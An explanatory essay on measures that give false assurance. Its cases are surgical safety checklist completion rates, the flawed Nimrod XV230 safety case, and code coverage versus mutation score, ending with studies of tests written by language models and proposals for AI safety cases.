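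Some of these items leave evidence that someone can check later, such as a specimen label, but others are conversations that leave only a tick. Suppose a surgeon expects heavy bleeding because scars from an earlier operation lie close to a large vein. The anaesthetist, expecting a routine case, has put in one narrow intravenous line and ordered no blood. At time out, the nurse reads out the item on blood loss. If the surgeon answers that the patient could lose a litre, the anaesthetist can put in a second line and send for blood before anyone cuts. If the surgeon is busy with the drapes and mutters that everything is fine, the nurse may still tick the box, and the record will look the same as if the surgeon had given the warning.

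### From the operating room to a published percentage

The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had nationwide programmes to introduce the checklist when the first large study of it appeared in January 2009, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). In October 2009, the health ministry of Ontario, Canada, announced that from April 2010 every hospital with operating rooms would have to use a checklist and publish how often it was completed, according to Windsor Regional Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance*.

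Health Quality Ontario defines an operation as compliant when a designated coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, confirms that the team has "implemented and or addressed" every task in all three stages. The hospital divides the number of compliant operations by the total and submits the result itself. Alberta Health Services' *Safe Surgery Checklist User Manual* also requires the team to document all three stages in the patient's record.

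Published completion rates are almost always close to 100%. Cambridge Memorial Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) lists half-yearly rates between 97.49% and 100% from 2013 to 2019. In 2016 the hospital reported a completed checklist for all 7,548 of its operations. Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist Completion* gives a provincial rate of 99.5% for the first half of 2025, although few hospitals submitted data for that year. One exception was the University of Ottawa Heart Institute, which Health Quality Ontario listed at 77.0% in the first half of 2023, when the province averaged 99.2%. Usually, though, a manager comparing two hospitals will find a difference of only a point or two.

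### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards, all aged 16 or over and having non-cardiac surgery. A full-time data collector at each hospital tracked deaths and major complications until the patient went home or 30 days had passed. Between the two periods, the researchers told each hospital what weaknesses its baseline data had shown, then had it introduce the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance.

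The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (P = 0.003), and the share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0% (P < 0.001). The fall in deaths was clearest in the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance (P = 0.18).

The study had no control group, because staff who moved between operating rooms would have carried the new habits with them. Haynes and colleagues argue that outcomes rarely improve this much in under a year without a cause. They could not exclude the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them. However, the result held whether or not a data collector was in the room.

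They also did not measure how often teams completed the whole checklist. They recorded six safety steps, including an airway assessment, timely antibiotics and a sponge count, but could not measure adherence to the introductions, briefings and debriefings. Teams performed all six steps for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. The hospitals, which the paper identifies only by number in its results, varied widely.

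| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Any complication, before | Any complication, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

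The hospitals whose scores rose most were not the ones whose complications fell most. Hospital 5 had by far the largest fall in complications, but its score stayed at zero. Its staff recorded no airway assessments in the second period, so every patient failed the measure. But they raised the share of patients receiving antibiotics correctly from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At hospital 1, the score was already high and barely moved, yet complications fell by more than a third. The unmeasured conversations may have helped there, or the cause may have been unrelated to the checklist; eight hospitals are too few to tell. Even a score based on what staff did, rather than what they ticked, was a poor guide to which hospitals improved.

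### Ontario

Ontario's rule allowed a much larger test. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) used administrative health data from 101 hospitals. They compared outcomes at each hospital over two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after. The earlier periods covered 109,341 procedures and the later ones 106,370. The adjusted risk of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). The adjusted risk of complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

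One reply is that the study lacked statistical power, since deaths are rare. A calculation from the P value shows that the data are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of about 18% to a rise of about 3%. That range excludes a near-halving like the one in the eight hospitals, but it includes reductions large enough to matter. The observed fall, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Low power is a weaker explanation for the complications result. With so many procedures, the study would probably have detected a true reduction of much more than 5%, and the eight-hospital study reported 36%. But administrative records may miss complications that a trained data collector would catch, which could hide some of the difference.

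Critics also point to the short follow-up. Hospitals had six months between the announcement and the deadline. WHO (2009) lists coaching, continuing feedback and early staff involvement among the conditions for success, but many Canadian clinicians had little of this. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports that some recalled learning about the checklist from a letter or memo, with little or no training.

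It is also possible that many Ontario teams never really carried out the checklist. Reported completion rates would be close to 100% whether teams did not really carry it out or carried it out with little effect, so the rates cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

### What observers saw

In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) compared records with observation at a children's hospital. Observers watched the stage before the incision in 142 operations, and the hospital's records showed full compliance for all of them. No team carried out every item in any of these operations, and on average teams covered four of thirteen. Because the record was the same every time, a recorded completion in this sample gave no information about whether the team had done the full checklist.

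Other observers found similar gaps. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained staff observed 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals that had reported the checklist was standard practice. Compliance was poor at all ten on the expected duration, the expected blood loss and the anaesthetist's concerns, all of which require someone to speak. Only 71% of observers reported that physicians took an active part. In *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist performance* (2016), trained observers judged that teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases.

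The gap can also differ greatly between stages. In 100 operations that Vogts and colleagues observed in New Zealand, teams performed sign in 99 times, time out 94 times and sign out twice, according to *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit*. With these counts, a hospital that published only its sign-in rate would report 99%, but it could report no more than 2% if it applied Ontario's definition honestly.

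In 2011, Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said staff reviewed the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several had known staff to mark it complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon explained that nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. A surgeon in British Columbia said that completing some part of the list was enough to count. Only 22 of the 607 physicians and 29 of the 306 nurses approached took part, so the interviews are better evidence of how false records arise than of how common they are.

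These studies measure how well recorded completion matches what the team did. They don't measure what managers believe when they read the record. The Ontario surgeon's remark suggests that staff expect managers to react to a gap, but a manager could do so and still doubt a completion rate of 99%.

### Scotland and the later evidence

The strongest national evidence for the checklist comes from Scotland. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) uses hospital records from 2000 to 2014. The share of surgical patients who died in hospital fell from 0.76% to 0.46%. Mortality hardly changed from year to year before the checklist, then fell by about 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals introduced it between 2008 and 2010. There was no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery. The researchers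 associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths.

The Scottish and Ontario results conflict less than they appear to. The midpoints of Ontario's two periods were about nine months apart. At Scotland's pace, mortality would have fallen by about 0.05 points in that time, and in Ontario it fell by 0.06. A study that compared only two three-month periods in Scotland might also have found no significant change. However, other things also change during a long follow-up. Scottish hospitals adopted the checklist within a wider patient safety programme, and the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths* quotes Atul Gawande, a co-author who had led the checklist's development, crediting "a multi-year effort". The comparison with other patients makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that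 of other changes in surgery.

Auckland City Hospital was one of the original eight hospitals. Moore and colleagues (2021) compared 9,475 patients there before the checklist with 10,589 afterwards. The 90-day death rate did not change significantly (4% before, 3% after; P = 0.40), though patients spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital. Outcomes had been improving since 2004, both before and after the hospital introduced the checklist.

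Reviews of the evidence have reached different conclusions. One review of 25 studies gives its findings in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. A more recent review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable. It covers 13 studies published before September 2022 and counts 12 as reporting lower mortality. But those 12 must include the Ontario and Auckland studies, where the falls were not statistically significant, because the one study left out is a Swiss study in which mortality rose. Overall, some benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain and probably smaller than the first study suggested.

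People who accept both the favourable outcomes and the observers' reports may conclude that the checklist works, but that its compliance rate is little evidence that anyone carried it out. The conclusion about compliance is well supported where rates are close to 100%. Whether the checklist itself works is harder to test. If teams rarely perform the whole list, any benefit must come from the parts they do perform, or from the training and reorganisation that arrived with it. At three of the eight original hospitals, for instance, staff had to change where they gave antibiotics. If defenders attribute every disappointing result to poor execution, no result can count against the checklist unless someone has measured execution independently.

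In a small American study by Bliss and colleagues (2012), which Qaiser and colleagues summarise, trained observers found that teams completed 97% of the checklist's sections in 73 operations. Complications or other adverse events followed 8.2% of these operations, compared with 15.9% of 246 operations in which the team had received the same training but did not use the checklist. The result favours the checklist, but the 8.2% represents only six patients, and the researchers did not assign the checklist at random.

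Records of checklist use can help predict patient outcomes when they separate users from non-users. Jammer and colleagues (2015) analysed data on 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, where about two-thirds of the hospitals used a checklist. Checklist use was associated with lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81 after adjustment for patients' risks. This does not prove that the checklist saved lives, because better-run hospitals may have been quicker to adopt it. A record of use can still be informative, even if only as a sign of a well-run hospital, but a compliance rate of 99.5% leaves almost no non-users to compare.

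## The Nimrod safety case: a finished document taken for a safe aircraft

In industries where a single failure can kill many people, regulators often require operators to produce a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. An operator might claim, for example, that a fire in one compartment is very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. It could argue that fuel rarely leaks there and that an extinguisher would put out any fire, and cite maintenance records and an inspection of the extinguisher as evidence. If the compartment has no extinguisher, the claim loses much of its support, even if the file looks complete.

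Safety cases spread in Britain after a 1974 law replaced many detailed safety rules with general goals. They became compulsory for offshore oil and gas after a 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". New regulations extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

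### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that had served in the Royal Air Force since 1969. Work on its safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave wrote that review, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the aircraft, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The project team therefore oversaw BAE's work and also wrote the last part of the case.

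Most of those involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, where it touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines. An earlier Board of Inquiry had considered a leaking fuel coupling equally likely. BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

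If Haddon-Cave was right about the overflow, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, and no other part of the aircraft had failed. The danger came from having them close together, and it had built up over three modifications: the duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning system fed by it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A safety case is supposed to reveal this kind of fault, which routine maintenance would not have found.

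The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger from the valve, although crews already knew fuel could escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes several further errors in the safety case about the bay and the fuel system.

| According to the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
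| The hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting | It operated routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

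Finding these errors did not require sophisticated analysis. Aircrew could have corrected the second, and maintenance staff the other three, but the manual concludes that the people preparing the case did not consult them properly. It adds that the imaginary suppression system could have discouraged readers from thinking further about a fire, because they would have believed the aircraft could put one out.

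### From a finished task to a safe aircraft

When BAE handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards it had identified were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some marked as both. For many of these, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified.

Haddon-Cave found that, at the handover meetings, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. BAE also deliberately concealed how many hazards remained open or unclassified, he found. The representatives of both organisations were "lulled into a false sense of security". QinetiQ had sent someone poorly briefed, and its staff asked no intelligent questions at the meetings.

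Counting the open hazards, the best available measure of completeness, would have exposed the problem in minutes and required no knowledge of fuel systems. But the project team did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing off the work, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. Both accepted a general assurance that the work was complete, whereas hospital managers who see a 99% completion rate at least have a figure based on records of each operation.

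The project team then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Such ratings usually combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is, so a catastrophic fire can be tolerable only if it is very unlikely. Army Technology reports that Group Captain George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber said the hazards were categorised at a meeting in August 2004. He also said nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later.

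The new rating filled the gap in the record without making the aircraft any safer. A careful reader could previously have seen that nobody had properly assessed H73, but would now have had to examine the assessment's reasoning to discover that it was wrong. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, an event that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so the team had time to reconsider its assumptions about the duct.

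The people involved believed the Nimrod was safe before the safety case existed. The safety case was their best chance to test that belief, but because it looked complete, they had a reason not to. The review is therefore better evidence that a false appearance of completeness reduced checking than that it changed anyone's opinion of the aircraft. It does not clearly show surrogation, in which a completed document takes the place of a safe aircraft in people's minds.

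The overseers also had other reasons to check less. In a later chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a ministry preoccupied with reorganisation and savings. The logistics organisation that included the project team had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrod. Baber said he sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain the team's failures but does not excuse them. A self-published critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, partly defends Baber and disputes the review's account of when the failures began. An overworked team might have neglected BAE's reports even after an honest handover, and one accident is not enough to tell how much difference the false assurance made.

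### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry prepare its own safety cases instead of outsourcing them, and rename them "Risk Cases". He wanted the new name because, in his view, the people who prepared safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for the new documents, which were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The Nimrod's safety case had been fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, and the operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that it existed.

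He also called for an independent airworthiness authority and a "questioning culture". In a 2013 speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he counted 84 recommendations and said the government had accepted almost all of them. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority. However, the new name for safety cases did not last, and the Authority's manual uses the old one. The Authority also recognised that safety cases were still too often stores of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Its audits found that how to develop and use a sound safety case was poorly defined and therefore poorly understood.

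Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces the review's criticisms in a guide for its inspectors and adds problems from its own experience. In one, different people separately approve the many documents that make up a large safety case, and everyone assumes the whole is fit for purpose once every document is signed. The guide lists completeness and validity as separate qualities of a good safety case. A complete case covers every activity and mode of operation, while a valid one matches the plant as it really is. The Nimrod's case was neither complete nor valid, and adding the missing hazards would not have corrected its false statements about the dry bay.

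### Whether safety cases were to blame

Safety engineers disagree about how far the accident counts against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. According to that document, the review identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave called the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", and in a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he said it had led to a culture of "paper safety". But he also concluded that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. If so, the accident is a reason to improve safety cases, as he recommended.

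BAE also blamed how people had done the work. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, held by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and promised to learn from it.

In 2008, the year before the review, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described several of the same problems in an article that Haddon-Cave thought should be compulsory reading. One of his examples is a diagram with the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, which cites the hazard log as evidence even though the log is less clear-cut. Kelly also warned that organisations train people to write safety cases but often neglect the skills needed to criticise them. In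 *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) still lists confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins expects a process in which engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe to help more than new tools or notations.

Not everyone accepts that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one engineer reported seeing no difference between assessments under safety case rules and those in civil aerospace, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both. The engineer was more worried about a software standard with weak requirements for accepting a program as "proven in use". The belief that 30 years of flying showed the Nimrod was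 safe rested on similar reasoning, which people can use under any system of regulation.

Accident statistics have not settled the matter. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence because governments are most likely to require safety cases where the work is already dangerous, as Britain did after Piper Alpha. Habli (2020) proposes research in *Safety Cases* into when safety case methods meet their users' needs and what it looks like when they are failing. Without such research, nobody can say how often a well-regarded safety case accompanies an unsafe system.

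Safety cases are not the only source of false assurance. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) found other kinds of safety activity that reassured people without justification. The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose food caused a disease outbreak. The butcher's hazard plan included physically impossible cooling speeds for meat and left out the handling of bought-in products, where the outbreak began. Inspectors visited the butcher and missed these deficiencies. Abolishing safety cases would probably not have protected the Nimrod if its overseers had accepted whatever replaced them just as readily.

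### Safety cases for AI systems

Some researchers now want developers to produce safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of such cases, cites both the Nimrod review and Kelly's article. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for both company self-regulation and government regulation, but warns that these systems' opaque inner workings and open-ended uses make it hard to predict how they will cause harm. That would make false claims harder to catch than on the Nimrod, where anyone who inspected the dry bay could have seen it had no fire suppression system.

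## Code coverage and the faults that tests miss

The Nimrod's overseers accepted a general assurance that the safety case was complete. Programmers can get an exact figure for code coverage, because a tool measures it automatically. This avoids the main weakness of surgical completion rates, which often included steps that the team had skipped. If the tool reports 90% coverage, then 90% of the code almost certainly ran, but it is much less clear what that implies about faults in the code.

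### How tests can run every line and find nothing

A test is code that runs part of a program on chosen inputs, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Statement coverage is the share of the program's executable statements that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of its branches that run, so a suite reaches 100% only if it makes every condition both true and false. Neither figure depends on the test oracle, the part of a test that checks whether the program's output is right. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line that gives the expected output and makes the test fail if the program returns anything else.

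Suppose a shop delivers free on orders of $50 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. A programmer writes the following function and test in Python, but uses "more than 50" where the rule requires "at least 50".

```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_delivery_charge():
    delivery_charge(80)
    delivery_charge(20)
```

The function wrongly charges $5 on an order of exactly $50. The test runs all three of the function's statements and both branches, so statement and branch coverage are 100%. But the test contains no assertion, so it would fail only if the function crashed, and would pass even if the function charged $1,000 for every delivery.

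Adding an assertion to a test is not always enough to detect a fault. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the program behave wrongly, and detects the fault when its oracle also flags the wrong behaviour. A programmer could improve the test in several ways without changing its coverage.

| Test | Coverage | Triggers the fault? | Detects the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs $80 and $20, asserts nothing | 100% | No | No |
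| Asserts that $80 is free and $20 costs $5 | 100% | No | No |
| Also runs $50, but asserts nothing about it | 100% | Yes | No |
| Also asserts that $50 costs $5 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Also asserts that $50 is free | 100% | Yes | Yes |

The fourth test is arguably the worst because it defines the faulty behaviour as correct, so it passes now and will fail if somebody fixes the function.

### Mutation score

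Nobody knows how many faults a real program contains, so researchers can't count the ones a test suite misses. Instead, they often plant faults. A mutation tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition, and runs the tests on every mutant. A suite kills a mutant if a test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

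Suppose the tool makes four mutants of the delivery function. One returns 1 instead of 0, one returns 6 instead of 5, one reverses the condition, and one changes "more than 50" to "at least 50". The test without assertions kills none of them, so its mutation score is 0% despite full coverage. The second test in the table kills the first three and scores 75%.

The fourth mutant is the correct function. To kill it, the programmer needs a test that passes on the existing function, so the test must assert that a $50 order costs $5. The mutation score would then reach 100% with the fault still in place. A programmer who looked at the surviving mutant might well notice the mistake, which is one reason to show undetected mutants to reviewers. The score measures the strength of the tests better than coverage does, but it can't establish that the program is correct, because it compares the program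 only with altered copies of itself and not with what the shop wanted.

### Whether higher coverage means stronger tests

Two studies presented at the same conference in 2014 reached apparently opposite conclusions about coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of developer-written tests. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on from each program's tests, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in all. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

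Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with the number of mutants killed using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on rank order. A tau of 0.9 means that if you pick two suites at random, the one with higher coverage also kills more mutants about 95% of the time. At 0, the suite with higher coverage is as likely to kill fewer mutants as more. When they ignored suite size, tau for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95 in all five programs.

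But larger suites tend to have higher coverage and to kill more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared suites with the same number of tests. The correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For Apache POI, a library for reading and writing Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. They concluded that suites with high coverage look effective largely because they contain many tests. They recommended using coverage to find poorly tested code but not as a quality target.

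In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Gopinath, Jensen and Groce compared about 250 Java projects, using each project's own tests and a second, tool-generated suite. They chose this design because programmers seldom choose between several suites for one program, and usually have one suite and want to know how good it is. Statement coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants killed, and predicted it better than branch coverage did. Adding the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

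An online note published with *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* adds an objection to one of the two scores in the other study. The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite kills, while the normalised score counts only mutants in lines that the suite runs. For example, a suite that runs 40% of the mutated code and one that runs 90% both have a normalised score of 80% if each kills 80% of the mutants in the code it runs, although the second kills more than twice as many in total. The normalised score removes most of the effect of coverage by design, so a low correlation between that score and coverage is unsurprising.

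The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the raw score, which also became less closely related to coverage when suite size was fixed. The normalised score is also useful to an overseer who wants to know whether the tests would detect a fault in a line they have run. In one of the five programs, the database HSQLDB, suites that ran more of the code tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran, with a correlation of −0.35 even when size was ignored.

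### Why fixing the size of a suite can mislead

Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the question together, with six other researchers. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), they argued that suite size is not a confounder and that researchers should not hold it fixed.

A confounder is a common cause that makes two things rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so someone who wants to know whether ice cream causes drowning should compare days with the same temperature. Comparing test suites of the same size would be right if size were a common cause of coverage and fault detection in this way, but programmers don't first decide to write 100 tests and then see what coverage they get. They may write a test because some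 code does not have one yet, and that test increases the suite's size, coverage and chance of finding a fault all at once.

Comparing only test suites of the same size can hide the fact that running more of a program finds more faults. Suppose a program has ten parts of equal length with one fault in each, and every test runs a different part and finds the fault there. A suite of three tests has 30% coverage and finds three faults, while a suite of eight has 80% coverage and finds eight, so coverage perfectly predicts the number of faults found. But a researcher who compares only suites of five tests can't measure this correlation, because every suite has 50% coverage and finds five faults.

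In real programs, size and coverage do not match this closely, so some correlation can remain when size is fixed. But the more closely they match, the less coverage varies among test suites of the same size. The correlation should therefore fall whether size is a confounder or simply grows as programmers cover more code, so a fall does not distinguish between these explanations. The number of tests is also a somewhat arbitrary measure of size, because a programmer can merge twenty tests into one without changing what they check.

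Chen and colleagues found another statistical problem in a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which fixed suite size to compare mutation scores with the detection of real faults. A suite either detects a given fault or does not, and if nearly all suites of some size detect it, the correlation has to be small. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests exposed the fault, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of detecting it. The largest possible correlation at that size was about 0.56. This problem matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed.

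Chen and colleagues then tried a different comparison with 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. They picked developer-written tests at random, kept only those that increased coverage, and stopped when coverage could go no higher. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size, so coverage was a better guide than the number of tests alone. But they were much less likely to detect it than the full set of developer-written tests, which had the same coverage, so an overseer who saw only the coverage percentage could not have told the two apart.

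Test suites chosen by mutation score lost much less of their ability to detect faults, though they needed more tests. The researchers got the best results by choosing tests by coverage until it could not increase further, and then by mutation score.

The argument about suite size matters less to an overseer than to a researcher, because an overseer comparing two suites for the same program is not holding their size fixed and has good reason to expect the one with higher coverage to catch more faults. But these studies all measured how well the tests would catch a fault, not whether programs with high coverage are more often correct. A program with weak tests can have few faults, and one that is well tested in most places can still have a serious fault where its tests are weak.

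In *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) measured the coverage of 100 open-source Java projects and counted the bugs that were reported against each release and later resolved by its developers. Projects with higher coverage did not have significantly fewer bugs (rank correlation −0.06, p = 0.56) or fewer bugs per line of code (0.16, p = 0.12). For individual files, the correlation between coverage and bugs per line was about −0.02, which is statistically significant only because there were so many files.

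Coverage divided by code complexity correlated moderately with a project's number of bugs (−0.36), but not with its bugs per line. The first correlation probably arose because large projects are more complex and have more bugs.

This does not show that testing is useless, because popular programs receive more bug reports and teams may write the most tests for code that has caused trouble before. Either could hide a benefit. Only eight of the projects had coverage above 75%, so the study also provides little evidence about the difference between 80% and 95% coverage. In an earlier study by Mockus and colleagues, which Kochhar and colleagues describe, higher coverage was associated with slightly fewer bugs after release in a call-centre system from Avaya, but with more in Microsoft's Windows Vista.

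### Tests that AI models write

Most of this evidence comes from tests that people wrote, often with some idea of what the program should do. Language models now write tests, usually from the code itself, and they can reach high coverage without strong assertions. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 models on TestEval, a set of 210 short Python programs. The tests ran 92% of the statements on average but killed only about 50% of the mutants. On 3,909 more complex functions from real software, statement coverage fell by about half, to 45%, while the mutation score fell by only about a fifth, to 40%.

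In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined whether coverage predicts the detection of real bugs. They gave 11 language models either the buggy or the corrected version of 318 Java functions with known bugs. The models wrote 101,123 tests across 13 settings, because some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

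When the models worked from corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation across the 13 settings was 0.86, though with so few points the true value could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.96. The measured correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.86 when the researchers kept three, five or ten tests per function. That fits the argument that suite size need not be a confounder, although these suites differ from those in the earlier dispute because each model had chosen how many tests a function needed.

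Among test suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was usually below 0.2. So coverage could help a company decide which model should write its tests, but it would be little help in judging whether one of that model's suites was better than another, which is what an overseer checking a particular piece of work usually needs to know.

When the models worked from buggy code, the correlations were weak in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a function that should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can store text in different forms, and the buggy version wrongly reports a difference when the same three letters are stored in two forms. Given the same instructions, a model wrote a test asserting that the two were equal when it saw the corrected function, and a test asserting that they were not when it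 saw the buggy one. The second test runs the faulty line and accepts the result, like the test asserting that a $50 order costs $5.

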